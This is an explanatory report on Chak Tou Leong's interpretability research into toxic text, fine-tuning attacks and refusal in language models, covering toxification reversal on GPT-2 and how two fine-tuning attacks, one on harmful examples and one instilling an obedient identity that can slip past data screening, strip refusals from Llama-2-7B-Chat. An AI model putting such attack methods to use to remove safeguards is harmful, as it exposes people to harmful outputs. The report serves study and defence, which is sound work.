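# Chak Tou Leong's research on toxicity, fine-tuning attacks and refusal in language models

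## Who Chak Tou Leong is, and how researchers look inside a language model

Chak Tou Leong is a computer scientist at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University who studies large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In safety research, Leong examines what happens inside a model when it produces toxic text, refuses a harmful request, or stops refusing. This work is part of interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations.

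Leong earned an engineering degree in computer science at Wuhan University in 2022, then began a doctorate at Hong Kong Polytechnic University under Wenjie (Maggie) Li. These details come from Leong's homepage, which is out of date and still describes Leong as a second-year student. The university's Natural Language Processing Group @PolyU lists the doctoral topic as the interpretability and security of language models and the dates as 2022 to 2026, so Leong may have finished by now. In April 2026 Li named Leong among the group members with papers accepted at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

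Safety is a small part of Leong's output. dblp's *Chak Tou Leong* bibliography, as of April 2025, runs from image restoration (2021) through map data and dialogue systems to agents and shortening models' written reasoning. Most of the listed works have a different first author, but Leong is first author on three, all about safety.

In *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (2023), Leong, Yi Cheng, Jiashuo Wang, Jian Wang and Li reduce toxic text by reversing a direction in a model's internal vectors. Leong and Cheng share first authorship. The paper appeared in Singapore at EMNLP, a conference on empirical methods in language processing. In *No Two Devils Alike* (2024), Leong, Cheng, Kaishuai Xu, Jian Wang, Hanlin Wang and Li compare two ways of training a chat model to stop refusing and conclude that they do different damage. This paper seems to have remained a preprint,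 as dblp had no conference version of it nearly a year after its release. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025), Leong, Qingyu Yin, Jian Wang and Li argue that refusal relies too heavily on a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the answer. The paper appeared at the ACL meeting in Vienna.

### Two kinds of model, two kinds of attack

The 2023 paper deals with pretrained models and the later two with chat models. "Unsafe" means something different in each case.

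A pretrained model has learned only to continue text. Given the opening of an abusive forum post, it will probably continue in the same tone. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) trace this to training text from the web, some of it racist, sexist or violent, and find that models can amplify such language as well as reproduce it. They scored the output with an automatic toxicity detector. A pretrained model also has not learned to refuse. If the prompt is a question about making a bomb, the model may add more questions, as if continuing a list.

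Chat models go through further training, called safety alignment, that teaches them to decline harmful requests while staying helpful on others. Their typical failure is compliance, which means answering a request they should have declined. Compliance and toxicity are separate problems. A toxicity detector would probably pass polite bomb-making instructions, and it might flag a refusal that repeats the user's insults. A method that makes a model's wording less toxic therefore may not improve its refusal of harmful requests.

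There are two broad ways to make a chat model comply with harmful requests. A jailbreak changes only the input, for example by rephrasing the request or disguising it as part of a story. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same, so other users are unaffected. A fine-tuning attack changes the weights. The attacker trains the model further, often on a handful of examples, until it answers even plainly worded harmful requests. This requires more access than a jailbreak, either a copy of the weights or a fine-tuning service that accepts the attacker's data.

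Researchers can study a jailbreak by keeping the model fixed and varying the input. To study a fine-tuning attack, they compare the models from before and after the attack on the same input.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even without an attacker. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that training an aligned model on entirely benign data consistently destroys its alignment, and that some methods meant to prevent this make it worse. With one of them, Vaccine, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model complies with) reached 99% in one of the paper's experiments.

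### From a request to the first word of the answer

In the 2024 paper, Leong and colleagues use the requests "How can I make a bomb" and "How can I make a pie" as examples, and this report does too. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, because its safety training was extensive. The model should refuse the first request and help with the second.

Before the model runs, the chat software wraps the request in a template, which adds fixed markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. In Llama-2-7B, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers.

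This is the starting point of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer of the model adds its output. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ stands for one token's stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$\mathbf{x}^{\ell} = \mathbf{x}^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}$$

The two added terms are the outputs of the layer's two parts, its attention heads and its MLP. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each part.)

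Only attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current token and every earlier one, computes the weighted sum of their value vectors, and adds the result to the residual stream. A head can therefore carry information about "bomb" to later positions but not to earlier ones. The MLP transforms each token's vector separately.

The two requests are identical up to the last word, so the streams at "How", "can", "I", "make" and "a" contain the same numbers in both runs. The runs first differ at "bomb" and "pie". The model starts its answer from the last token of the template, some positions later, so whatever leads it to refuse the bomb request has to reach that position through attention.

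After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by another table, the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose that after the bomb request "Sorry" has a logit of 20 and "Sure" a logit of 14 (invented numbers). "Sorry" is then $e^{6}$, or about 400, times as likely as "Sure". The model draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one.

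The first token of a reply matters because every later token builds on it. Leong and colleagues treat the reply's opening tone as a separate stage of refusal because earlier jailbreaks had worked especially well by altering it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that an ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse before its first answer token, whereas a newer reasoning model first writes out a chain of thought.

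### Reading the vectors

The simplest way to inspect a vector partway through the model is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to it as if it were the final one. With the bomb request, if "Sorry" already scores far above "Sure" when the lens is applied to the last token's stream after layer 20, the refusal has taken shape by that layer. The lens also works on parts of the sum, such as the output of one layer's attention, where it gives that output's direct effect on the final scores. It misses indirect effects, in which a later layer transforms what an earlier one wrote, and it doesn't help with information that favours no particular next word.

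Activation patching tests which vectors cause a behavior. The researcher runs the model on both requests, stores the vectors from the bomb run, and then repeats the pie run with one vector replaced by its counterpart from the bomb run. If the model now refuses to explain pies, the swapped-in vector carried the information needed for refusal. Repeating this for every layer and token position maps where that information is located. The two requests should differ in as few words as possible, because otherwise the swap also carries over differences unrelated to harmfulness.

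A common score for the result uses the gap $D$ between the "Sorry" logit and the "Sure" logit:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{pie}}}{D_{\text{bomb}} - D_{\text{pie}}}$$

If $D$ is 6 in the bomb run, −6 in the pie run and 3 after the patch, recovery is 9/12, or 75%. The 2024 paper prints a shorter formula, which uses the "Sorry" logit from the patched and bomb runs and the "Sure" logit from the pie run only. Leong and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. It equals 1 when the patch fully restores refusal, but it does not necessarily equal 0 when the patch changes nothing. If the patch moves only the "Sorry" logit, both formulas rank the positions for a given pair in the same order, but the percentages are less certain.

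A probe is a small classifier that a researcher fits to the model's vectors. The kind that matters most here is the difference-in-means probe. Leong and colleagues collect the residual stream at the last token position $T$ for $n$ harmful and $n$ harmless requests and subtract one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{d}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}_{\text{harmful},i,T} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}_{\text{harmless},i,T}$$

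After rescaling this direction, they score a new request by $p(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each layer has its own probe.

In a simplified example with two numbers per vector and no rescaling, the harmful requests average (2, 1) and the harmless ones (−2, 1), so the direction is the difference, (4, 0). A new request with the vector (1, 5) gives a product of 4 and a score of 0.98, so the probe classes it as harmful. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

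Leong and colleagues judge their probes by F1, which penalizes both missed harmful requests and false alarms, and by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

### What a probe cannot show

A high score means that the two classes of request can be distinguished in the vector, but not that the model uses the difference. The stream at the last token holds much about the request, perhaps its length or language, and much of this may not affect whether the model refuses. The probe is the researcher's addition, and the model can run without using the direction the probe finds.

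One of the two attacked models in the 2024 paper complies with harmful requests even though a probe still separates them from harmless ones almost as well as before the attack. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), on which Leong is second author after Qingyu Yin, reports something similar in reasoning models. The team applied a linear probe for refusal at successive token positions. In many poorly aligned models, the refusal score stayed high throughout the chain of thought, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Anyone who probed only the middle of the reasoning would have predicted a refusal. The team had to intervene on the models to find the cause of the drop. They identified a sparse set of attention heads that suppressed refusal, and disabling 3% of these brought attack success rates below 10%.

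Probes can also detect the wrong difference between two sets of requests. For the 2024 paper, Leong and colleagues wrote 110 harmful requests by hand and took an equal number of harmless ones from an existing instruction dataset. They used half of the combined set to find the direction and the other half to test it. If the handwritten requests are shorter or blunter than the others, a probe may partly be measuring style. The team therefore ran a second test on requests from two other datasets. This is a sensible check, but it does not quite remove the doubt, because the harmful and harmless requests in that test also come from different sources.

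A probe can also fail when its inputs no longer resemble the data it was trained on. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* describes this problem in SAP, a defence that uses a safety probe to guide its adjustments during fine-tuning. The probe had learned from harmful examples and never activated on purely benign training data, and the adjustments then pointed in arbitrary directions.

### Steering

To steer a model, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to its vectors while it generates text, $\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the vectors the other way. In the toy case, $\alpha = -0.5$ moves (1, 5) to (−1, 5), and the probe's score falls from 0.98 to 0.02. The arithmetic guarantees that drop, so the real test is whether the model's text also changes, e.g. whether it now answers the bomb request. If it does, the direction has some causal effect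 on the behaviour, which a probe alone can't establish. A large $\alpha$ can also push the vectors far from any that occurred in training and garble the output, so the researcher needs to check that the text is still fluent as well as what it says.

How well a single direction controls refusal depends on the model. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) contrast chat models with reasoning models and find that the chain of thought in reasoning models disrupts simple steering of refusal.

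Steering appealed to Leong and colleagues in their 2023 paper because it requires few resources. Fine-tuning a model to be less toxic takes a lot of computation, and methods that filter its word choices need additional components and can make the text less fluent. The researchers wanted to get the correction from the pretrained model itself, and they applied it inside the attention layers.

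## Reducing toxic text by reversing a direction inside the model

The 2023 method builds on a pretrained language model's tendency to write toxic text when the prompt opens by announcing that the text to follow is toxic. Leong and colleagues reasoned that the announcement must shift the model's internal vectors, and that they could measure this shift and apply it in the opposite direction.

Asking the model for clean text would be simpler, but pretrained models of that period often handled negation incorrectly. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) point out in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* that even a human who reads "the following text is not racist" expects the text to have some connection to racism.

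### Finding the direction

The method takes two passes through the model to generate each token. In the first pass, the model processes two versions of the prompt side by side, identical except for their prefixes. One begins with the negative prefix "The following text is abusive, harmful, negative, obscene, racist, rude and toxic". The other begins with a positive prefix of the same form, with words such as "kind", "polite" and "respectful".

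At the last token, each attention head computes its weighted sum of value vectors, and the result differs between the two versions. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the toxification direction is the difference:

$$\Delta\mathbf{v}^{\ell,h} = \mathbf{v}^{\ell,h}_{\text{negative}} - \mathbf{v}^{\ell,h}_{\text{positive}}$$

GPT-2 large, the model in the experiments, has 36 layers with 20 heads each, so there are 720 such directions. The method recomputes all of them for every new token, whereas ordinary steering usually adds one fixed direction. Leong and colleagues use only the last token because changing earlier ones would pull the continuation away from the prompt.

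### Subtracting it

In the second pass, the model processes the original prompt without a prefix. The method subtracts each head's direction from its value at the last token, after multiplying the direction by two scaling factors:

$$\lambda_{\text{norm}} = 1 + \lVert\Delta\mathbf{v}\rVert \qquad \lambda_{\text{sim}} = 1 + \max\{0, \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{v}_{\text{prefix}})\}$$

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{v} - \lambda_{\text{norm}}^{\alpha}\,\lambda_{\text{sim}}^{\beta}\,\Delta\mathbf{v}$$

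The first factor grows with the length of the direction, so a head whose value changes more with the choice of prefix gets a larger correction. The second uses the cosine between the head's current value and its value at the last token of the negative prefix, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{prefix}}$. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Leong and colleagues treat a positive cosine as a sign of toxicity and ignore negative ones. The exponents $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.6$ set how much each factor counts. The researchers tried a range of values and chose these as a compromise between low toxicity and fluent text.

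Finally, the method renormalises the result. It joins the values of all heads in a layer into one long vector and rescales this to its length before the subtraction:

$$\mathbf{v}^{\ell}_{\text{new}} \leftarrow \mathbf{v}^{\ell}_{\text{new}} \cdot \frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}^{\ell}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{v}^{\ell}_{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

This keeps the vectors close to the size that the rest of the model normally receives.

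If a layer has a single head with a value of (2, 1), a direction of (1, 0) and a cosine of 0.5, the scaling factors are 2 and 1.5. Raising them to their exponents gives about 1.32 and 1.28, whose product is 1.68. Subtracting 1.68 times the direction leaves (0.32, 1). This shortens the vector from 2.24 to 1.05, so renormalisation multiplies both numbers by 2.13, giving about (0.68, 2.13). The number on the toxic axis has fallen by two thirds, and the other has more than doubled, even though the direction has no component there. Renormalisation therefore amplifies whatever else the heads carry, including in heads that needed little correction.

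### The difference from self-debiasing

Schick and colleagues had already used negative prefixes to reduce toxicity, in a method called self-debiasing. It penalises possible next words that the prefix makes more likely. If $p$ is a word's probability without the prefix and $p^{-}$ is its probability with the prefix, self-debiasing multiplies $p$ by $e^{\lambda(p - p^{-})}$ whenever $p^{-}$ is larger than $p$.

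Suppose "slap" has a 4% probability after the plain prompt and 10% after the prefixed one. With $\lambda = 50$, the multiplier is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, so the probability of "slap" drops to 0.2% before a final step rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

Self-debiasing edits the model's output and leaves its internal calculation unchanged. Xu and colleagues also worked on the output. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text that GPT-2 had written, then favoured candidate words to which the toxic copy assigned low probability. Toxification reversal instead changes what the attention heads pass to the later layers, which use it to compute the next word.

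### Results on GPT-2

Leong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They took 9,907 prompts (7,785 non-toxic and 2,122 toxic) from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings from English web pages, and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt.

The main measure is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic. This is a strict test, because a model with only a 2% chance of producing toxic text in each continuation would score about 40%.

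The standard scorer for such tests is Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is. It was too slow for this many texts, so the researchers trained a classifier to imitate it. The classifier reached about 95% accuracy on held-out examples.

They measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a second, larger model finds the text predictable. For a continuation of $n$ tokens,

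$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the larger model, here GPT-2 XL, gives each token after the text before it. A perplexity of 11 means that GPT-2 XL was about as uncertain as if it had to pick among 11 equally likely tokens each time.

The comparison included two other methods that need additional training. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text. The method in *DExperts* (2021) runs two more language models beside the original, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text, and shifts the original's word probabilities towards those of the non-toxic model.

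| Method | Non-toxic prompts: toxic continuation | Perplexity | Toxic prompts: toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unchanged | 38.2% | 11.29 | 84.2% | 11.85 |
| Self-debiasing ($\lambda = 100$) | 20.3% | 21.09 | 65.5% | 23.32 |
| DAPT | 18.9% | 19.72 | 57.0% | 22.47 |
| DExperts | 10.0% | 12.55 | 42.2% | 13.59 |
| Toxification reversal | 17.5% | 13.14 | 62.5% | 13.77 |

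On non-toxic prompts, toxification reversal more than halved the rate of toxic continuations, with a slight loss of fluency. It was much less effective on toxic prompts, most of which still led to at least one toxic continuation.

The positive prefix matters mainly for fluency. When the researchers compared the negative prefix with the plain prompt instead, the rate on non-toxic prompts fell slightly, to 15.2%, but perplexity rose to 15.76.

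Leong and colleagues' method detoxified slightly better than DAPT, a fine-tuning baseline, on non-toxic prompts. On toxic prompts DAPT did better, scoring 57.0% against their method's 62.5% (lower is better), though DAPT's text was less fluent. So their claim that the method detoxifies better than the fine-tuning baselines holds for DAPT only on non-toxic prompts.

### The dispute over DExperts

DExperts had lower toxicity than toxification reversal on both kinds of prompt, and slightly lower perplexity. But it used about three times as many parameters (2,322 million against 774 million) and took longer per sample (943 milliseconds against 828).

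Leong and colleagues also argue that the automatic scorer probably understates the toxicity of DExperts' output, because the additional models in DExperts may have learned patterns similar to the scorer's. When the researchers read samples themselves, they found that the scorer mislabeled toxic text as non-toxic more often when it came from DExperts.

Separate work also gives reason to distrust automatic toxicity scores. In the human evaluation by Schick and colleagues, Perspective API flagged 69% of GPT-2 XL's continuations as toxic, while human raters flagged 39%. But self-debiasing cut toxicity by about half on both measures, so automatic scores can misstate how much text is toxic and still rank methods correctly.

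Leong and colleagues asked three graduate students to compare continuations from toxification reversal with those from rival methods, using 50 prompts for each rival. The students judged toxification reversal's continuations less toxic than those from DExperts in 18.8% of cases, more toxic in 9.4%, and tied in the rest. Their agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.244 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

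Fifty prompts and three raters should give 150 judgements, but the published percentages fit 117 (22 wins, 11 losses and 84 ties), so some comparisons seem to be missing. Even if every judgement were independent, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 about 8% of the time. The result is compatible with inflated scores for DExperts but doesn't establish that toxification reversal is better.

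Later tests by other teams produced conflicting rankings. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, used GPT-2 large with a similar sampling method and again found DExperts less toxic than toxification reversal, at 8.9% against 23.5%, though DExperts had much worse perplexity. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, found the opposite on 1,199 especially difficult prompts, where toxification reversal cut the toxic rate from 63.9% to 32.1% and DExperts cut it to 56.2%.

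Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, probably explains this. Saglam and Kalogerias set it very low, so nearly all the probability fell on a few words. They found that SASA, another method of adjusting word probabilities, had almost no effect under these conditions, and DExperts may have failed for the same reason. Toxification reversal and both rival methods did far worse in this test than Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TIDE, which scored 0.3%, but TIDE adjusts each prompt's embeddings until the output passes the toxicity scorer.

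All of these scores measure wording. Leong and colleagues give a sample prompt that ends with "before threatening to". Unchanged GPT-2 continued it with a crudely worded threat to knock out a man in the audience. With toxification reversal, the model wrote "[expletive]" instead of the swear word but still made the threat.

### Which layers matter

Leong and colleagues switched the correction off in some layers to find out where it has its effect. Switching it off in the lower layers, up to about layer 16, made little difference. They write that toxicity "decreases remarkably" when they removed it from the middle-upper layers, which would mean that the method works better without the correction in those layers.

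The plot shows the opposite, that removing the correction raises toxicity. It reports expected maximum toxicity, which is the worst score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The full method scores 0.329 and unchanged GPT-2 scores 0.457, while the scale for the partial versions runs from about 0.34 to 0.44. The paper's wording seems to be a slip, and the conclusion that middle-upper layers matter most still follows. That conclusion is also useful in practice, because skipping the bottom 16 layers reduced the time per sample from 828 to 756 milliseconds.

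Two further analyses give weaker support for this. Across 1,000 non-toxic prompts, the size of a head's scaling factor $\lambda_{\text{norm}}$ correlated with the drop in toxicity mostly in the middle-upper layers, and even there the correlations were only around 0.25 or less.

The researchers also applied the logit lens to a prompt that ends "Put your hand in my face and I'm going to". They tracked 14 violent or obscene verbs, such as "slap" and "kill". In unchanged GPT-2, the combined probability of these verbs rose to nearly 100% at layer 24 and ended above 20%. With toxification reversal, it was close to zero from about layer 16, and the sampled continuations included "hug you" and "ask for a raise". This is only one prompt, and the researchers picked it because it provokes violent replies.

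### Limits, and what happened on larger models

Leong and colleagues name two main limits. First, the method can only suppress what the negative prefix brings out. If a model has learned a slur without connecting it to words like "racist" or "toxic", the prefix won't evoke it and the subtraction won't remove it. They expected this to be a problem particularly for small models. Second, the method needs access to the model's internal vectors, so it can't be used on models available only through an API.

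On larger models, toxification reversal had a different problem: it sharply raised perplexity. When Li and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-7B, the toxic rate fell from 55.0% to 31.8%, but perplexity rose from 17.7 to 84.0. Perplexity rose about as steeply on two other models of similar size. They conclude that the method works well on small models but adapts badly to large ones. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and settings chosen for GPT-2 may not carry over to larger models, but the pattern across three models is hard to dismiss.

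DeStein also uses a direction for each attention head, but computes it once by averaging over many pairs of toxic and polite sentences, so it doesn't need an additional pass for every token. In the DeStein paper's timing tests on GPT-2 large, DeStein slowed generation by 14%, while toxification reversal slowed it by 73%. On Llama-2-7B, DeStein had a toxic rate of 17.0% and a perplexity of 29.2.

### Detoxification after GPT-2

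GPT-2 was already an old model in 2023, and the numbers above are now mainly of historical interest. Some later methods train the model once on model-generated text, so generation afterwards needs no extra computation.

*UNIDETOX* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a reversed direction to the weights instead of the vectors. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on hate speech to make a toxic version. They then generated text to which the original model assigned a high probability and the toxic version a low one. By their derivation, training on this text moves a model's weights in roughly the opposite direction to the change that made GPT-2 XL toxic.

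The same text also reduced toxicity in other models. On Llama-2-7B, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 58% to 29% for the kinds of hate speech the toxic version had learned, and from 49% to 26% for other kinds. But the output became more repetitive, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 41.7% to 36.3%. With a lower learning rate, the first rate fell only to 55%.

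*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) presents Self-Reflective Detoxification, a method for chat models. The model first lists expressions in its own output that it classifies as offensive. Whenever one of these appears during generation, the model checks the whole sentence and rewrites it if it classifies the sentence as toxic. The researchers then fine-tune the model to prefer the rewritten sentences to the originals. Like toxification reversal, this method relies on what the model has already learned about toxicity, but recent chat models can apply it directly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguished toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995.

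It still produced toxic text in 39.5% of its responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech. After the training, its rate fell to 20.0%, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 37.1% to 13.7%. These are shares of all responses, so they aren't comparable with the earlier figures for the worst of 25.

Comparing new methods with old ones will soon be harder because Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically. Because its scores have changed over time, Saglam and Kalogerias reran every older method for their comparison. After the closure, researchers will need another scorer to rerun older methods this way.

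Training doesn't necessarily remove toxicity permanently, either. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, report that several earlier training methods made only superficial changes. Probes could still find harmful directions in the detoxified models, and further fine-tuning easily brought the toxic output back. Toxification reversal doesn't change the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the correction.

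## How two fine-tuning attacks damage three stages of refusal

In their 2024 paper, Leong and colleagues moved from studying toxic text to studying refusal, and asked whether two fine-tuning attacks damage a chat model in the same way. The answer matters for defence because a repair designed for one kind of damage may not work on another.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) introduced both attacks in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. The Explicit Harmful Attack (EHA) trains a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The Identity-Shifting Attack (ISA) trains it to adopt an obedient identity. ISA's training data contains nothing openly toxic, so a company that screens its customers' data for harmful content could miss the attack. After either attack, the model answers almost any harmful request, including kinds absent from the training data. Qi and colleagues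 found that fine-tuning on benign datasets also weakens refusal, though less.

Leong and colleagues ran both attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 rated the answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 means full compliance. Each attack raised the average from about 1 to about 4.5, and about three quarters of the answers scored 5. To compare the two attacked models internally, the researchers chose versions with closely matching scores, so the differences they found probably don't come from one attack being stronger.

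### The three stages

Leong and colleagues divide refusal into recognising a harmful request, starting to refuse, and completing the refusal. Recognition includes turning the harmful features of the request into an internal refusal signal. Starting to refuse means producing a word such as "Sorry". Completing the refusal means finishing the answer without harmful content, perhaps adding a reason or a safer suggestion. With the bomb request, a model could fail by treating "bomb" like "pie", by recognising the danger but opening with "Sure", or by opening with "Sorry" but then giving instructions.

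The researchers chose this division, and nothing in the model's architecture marks where a stage ends. Later work supports separating recognizing harmful requests from refusing them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along either makes a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, they added a question to harmless requests asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

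### Recognising a harmful request

Leong and colleagues first located the recognition stage in the original model, using activation patching on 55 pairs of requests that differed in only a few harmful words, like the bomb and pie requests. Information from the harmful words reached the last token before the answer at around layer 14, and later layers turned it into a refusal signal. From about layer 14 to the end, probes at that token could also clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

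The researchers then applied the same probes to the attacked models. After EHA, the requests were still easy to separate at layer 14, but the probes did much worse beyond layer 19. After ISA, the probes performed almost as well throughout as they had on the original model. Leong and colleagues conclude that EHA, but not ISA, disrupts the harm signal as it passes through the upper layers.

They also found that EHA moved the vectors of harmful requests much further than those of harmless ones, whereas ISA moved both by about the same distance. They infer that ISA's shift is at right angles to the harmfulness direction.

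Distance alone can't establish this. In the earlier toy example, harmful requests average (2, 1), harmless ones average (−2, 1), and the probe's direction is (4, 0). An attack that adds (0, 3) to every vector moves both groups by 3 and leaves the probe's scores unchanged. An attack that adds (−3, 0) also moves both groups by 3, but the harmful average becomes (−1, 1) and its score drops from nearly 1 to 0.02. The probe would then class both groups as harmless, even though harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones. The probes' performance held steady after ISA, which makes a sideways shift like the first more likely.

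A more serious problem is that the probes may partly detect style. This weakens the finding about ISA most, because a probe that detects style could keep working even if the model had stopped recognizing harm. The patching experiment avoids this problem by using matched pairs, but Leong and colleagues used it to trace recognition in the original model, not to compare the attacks.

The layer at which the requests become separable also depends on the probe and the data. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate classifier to each attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat and reached nearly 100% accuracy from the earliest layers. Layer 14 is therefore better understood as the point where the information reaches the last token in a form that affects refusal, which is what the patching measured.

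### The first words of the answer

For the second stage, Leong and colleagues collected the most common first tokens of the answers and measured how each attack changed their logits. They called a token suppressed if its logit fell by more than 1 and boosted if it rose by more than 1.

| | EHA | ISA |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed tokens, average change | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| "Unfortunately" | −7.2 | −2.7 |
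| Boosted tokens, average change | +4.1 | +3.9 |
| "Here" | +3.7 | +4.5 |

The published average for EHA covers eleven suppressed tokens, while the one for ISA covers eight. On the eight tokens that both attacks suppressed, EHA's average fall is 8.0, so the gap between the attacks is slightly larger than in the published averages. EHA also strongly boosted tokens that begin a list, such as "1" and "First".

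EHA raised "Here" by 3.7 and lowered "Sorry" by 10.3, which multiplied the odds of "Here" against "Sorry" by $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. For ISA, the factor was $e^{9.6}$, or about 15,000, which is still enough to turn a confident refusal into compliance.

The researchers used the logit lens to find which parts of the model caused these changes. Under both attacks, the MLP in the last layer contributed most. It mainly raised the logits of the boosted tokens and did little to lower those of the refusal tokens. Attention in the upper layers, after layer 23, also promoted the boosted tokens. The combined effect of the MLP and attention outweighed the refusal signal still coming from lower layers.

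The attacks differed in how they affected the MLPs before the last layer. EHA made those in about layers 18 to 23 contribute less to refusal words, while ISA barely affected refusal words through the MLPs. By elimination, ISA's smaller reduction probably comes mostly through attention.

Layers 18 to 23 overlap with the layers where the probes begin to fail after EHA. Leong and colleagues infer that EHA weakens the harm signal by suppressing these MLPs' output towards refusal. The overlap makes this plausible, but the MLPs could also be contributing less because the signal reaching them is already weaker. The researchers could have tested their inference by putting the original MLP outputs back into the attacked model and checking whether the signal and the refusals returned.

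The change in first words also appears in newer models. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning lowered the probability that an answer opens with a refusal in five models, from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The logit lens showed the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B moving from refusal words to affirmative and code-related ones.

### Completing a refusal

An attacked model might still complete a refusal safely if given its opening words. To test this, Leong and colleagues sampled refusals from the original model, cut them off at various lengths, and had the attacked models continue them. A safety classifier then checked each continuation for harmful content.

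They report the normalised unsafe rate:

$$\text{normalised unsafe rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe answers with a refusal prefix}}{\text{unsafe answers without a prefix}}$$

If a model gives 40 unsafe answers without a prefix and 20 with one, the rate is 50%. The measured rates stayed near 50% even with a 50-token prefix, which is long enough for an apology and most of an explanation. The prefix therefore prevented about half of the unsafe answers, but in the other half the model still wrote harmful content after the refusal.

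ISA did more damage here than EHA. Adding Llama-2's default safety prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, helped both attacked models only slightly.

### How well the evidence separates the attacks

EHA suppressed refusal words about twice as strongly as ISA, but the ISA model was worse at completing a refusal it had been made to start. This is good evidence that the two attacked models differ in more than the strength of the attack. The evidence doesn't depend on the probes, so the problem of style doesn't affect it.

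It is less certain that the difference holds for the two types of attack in general, because Leong and colleagues used one model and one small training set for each attack. Another set of harmful examples might have changed different layers, and another obedient identity might have left the model better able to complete refusals. Testing several variants of each attack would show whether EHA models resemble one another more than they resemble ISA models.

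Leong and colleagues acknowledge that two attacks don't cover every possibility, that using a single model limits how far the results generalise, and that they did not examine individual attention heads. They argue that the attacks are representative, that Llama-2-7B-Chat had especially thorough safety training, and that their methods can be applied to other models. Other researchers can indeed repeat the analysis, but they may not get the same result. Later studies of attacked models have mostly used openly harmful training data, so they test the account of EHA more than the contrast with ISA.

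### Detecting harmful requests after an attack

Leong and colleagues suggest that probes in the middle layers might detect harmful requests even in an attacked model, because probes in layers 14 to 16 stayed accurate after both attacks. A company could then screen requests without running a separate safety classifier.

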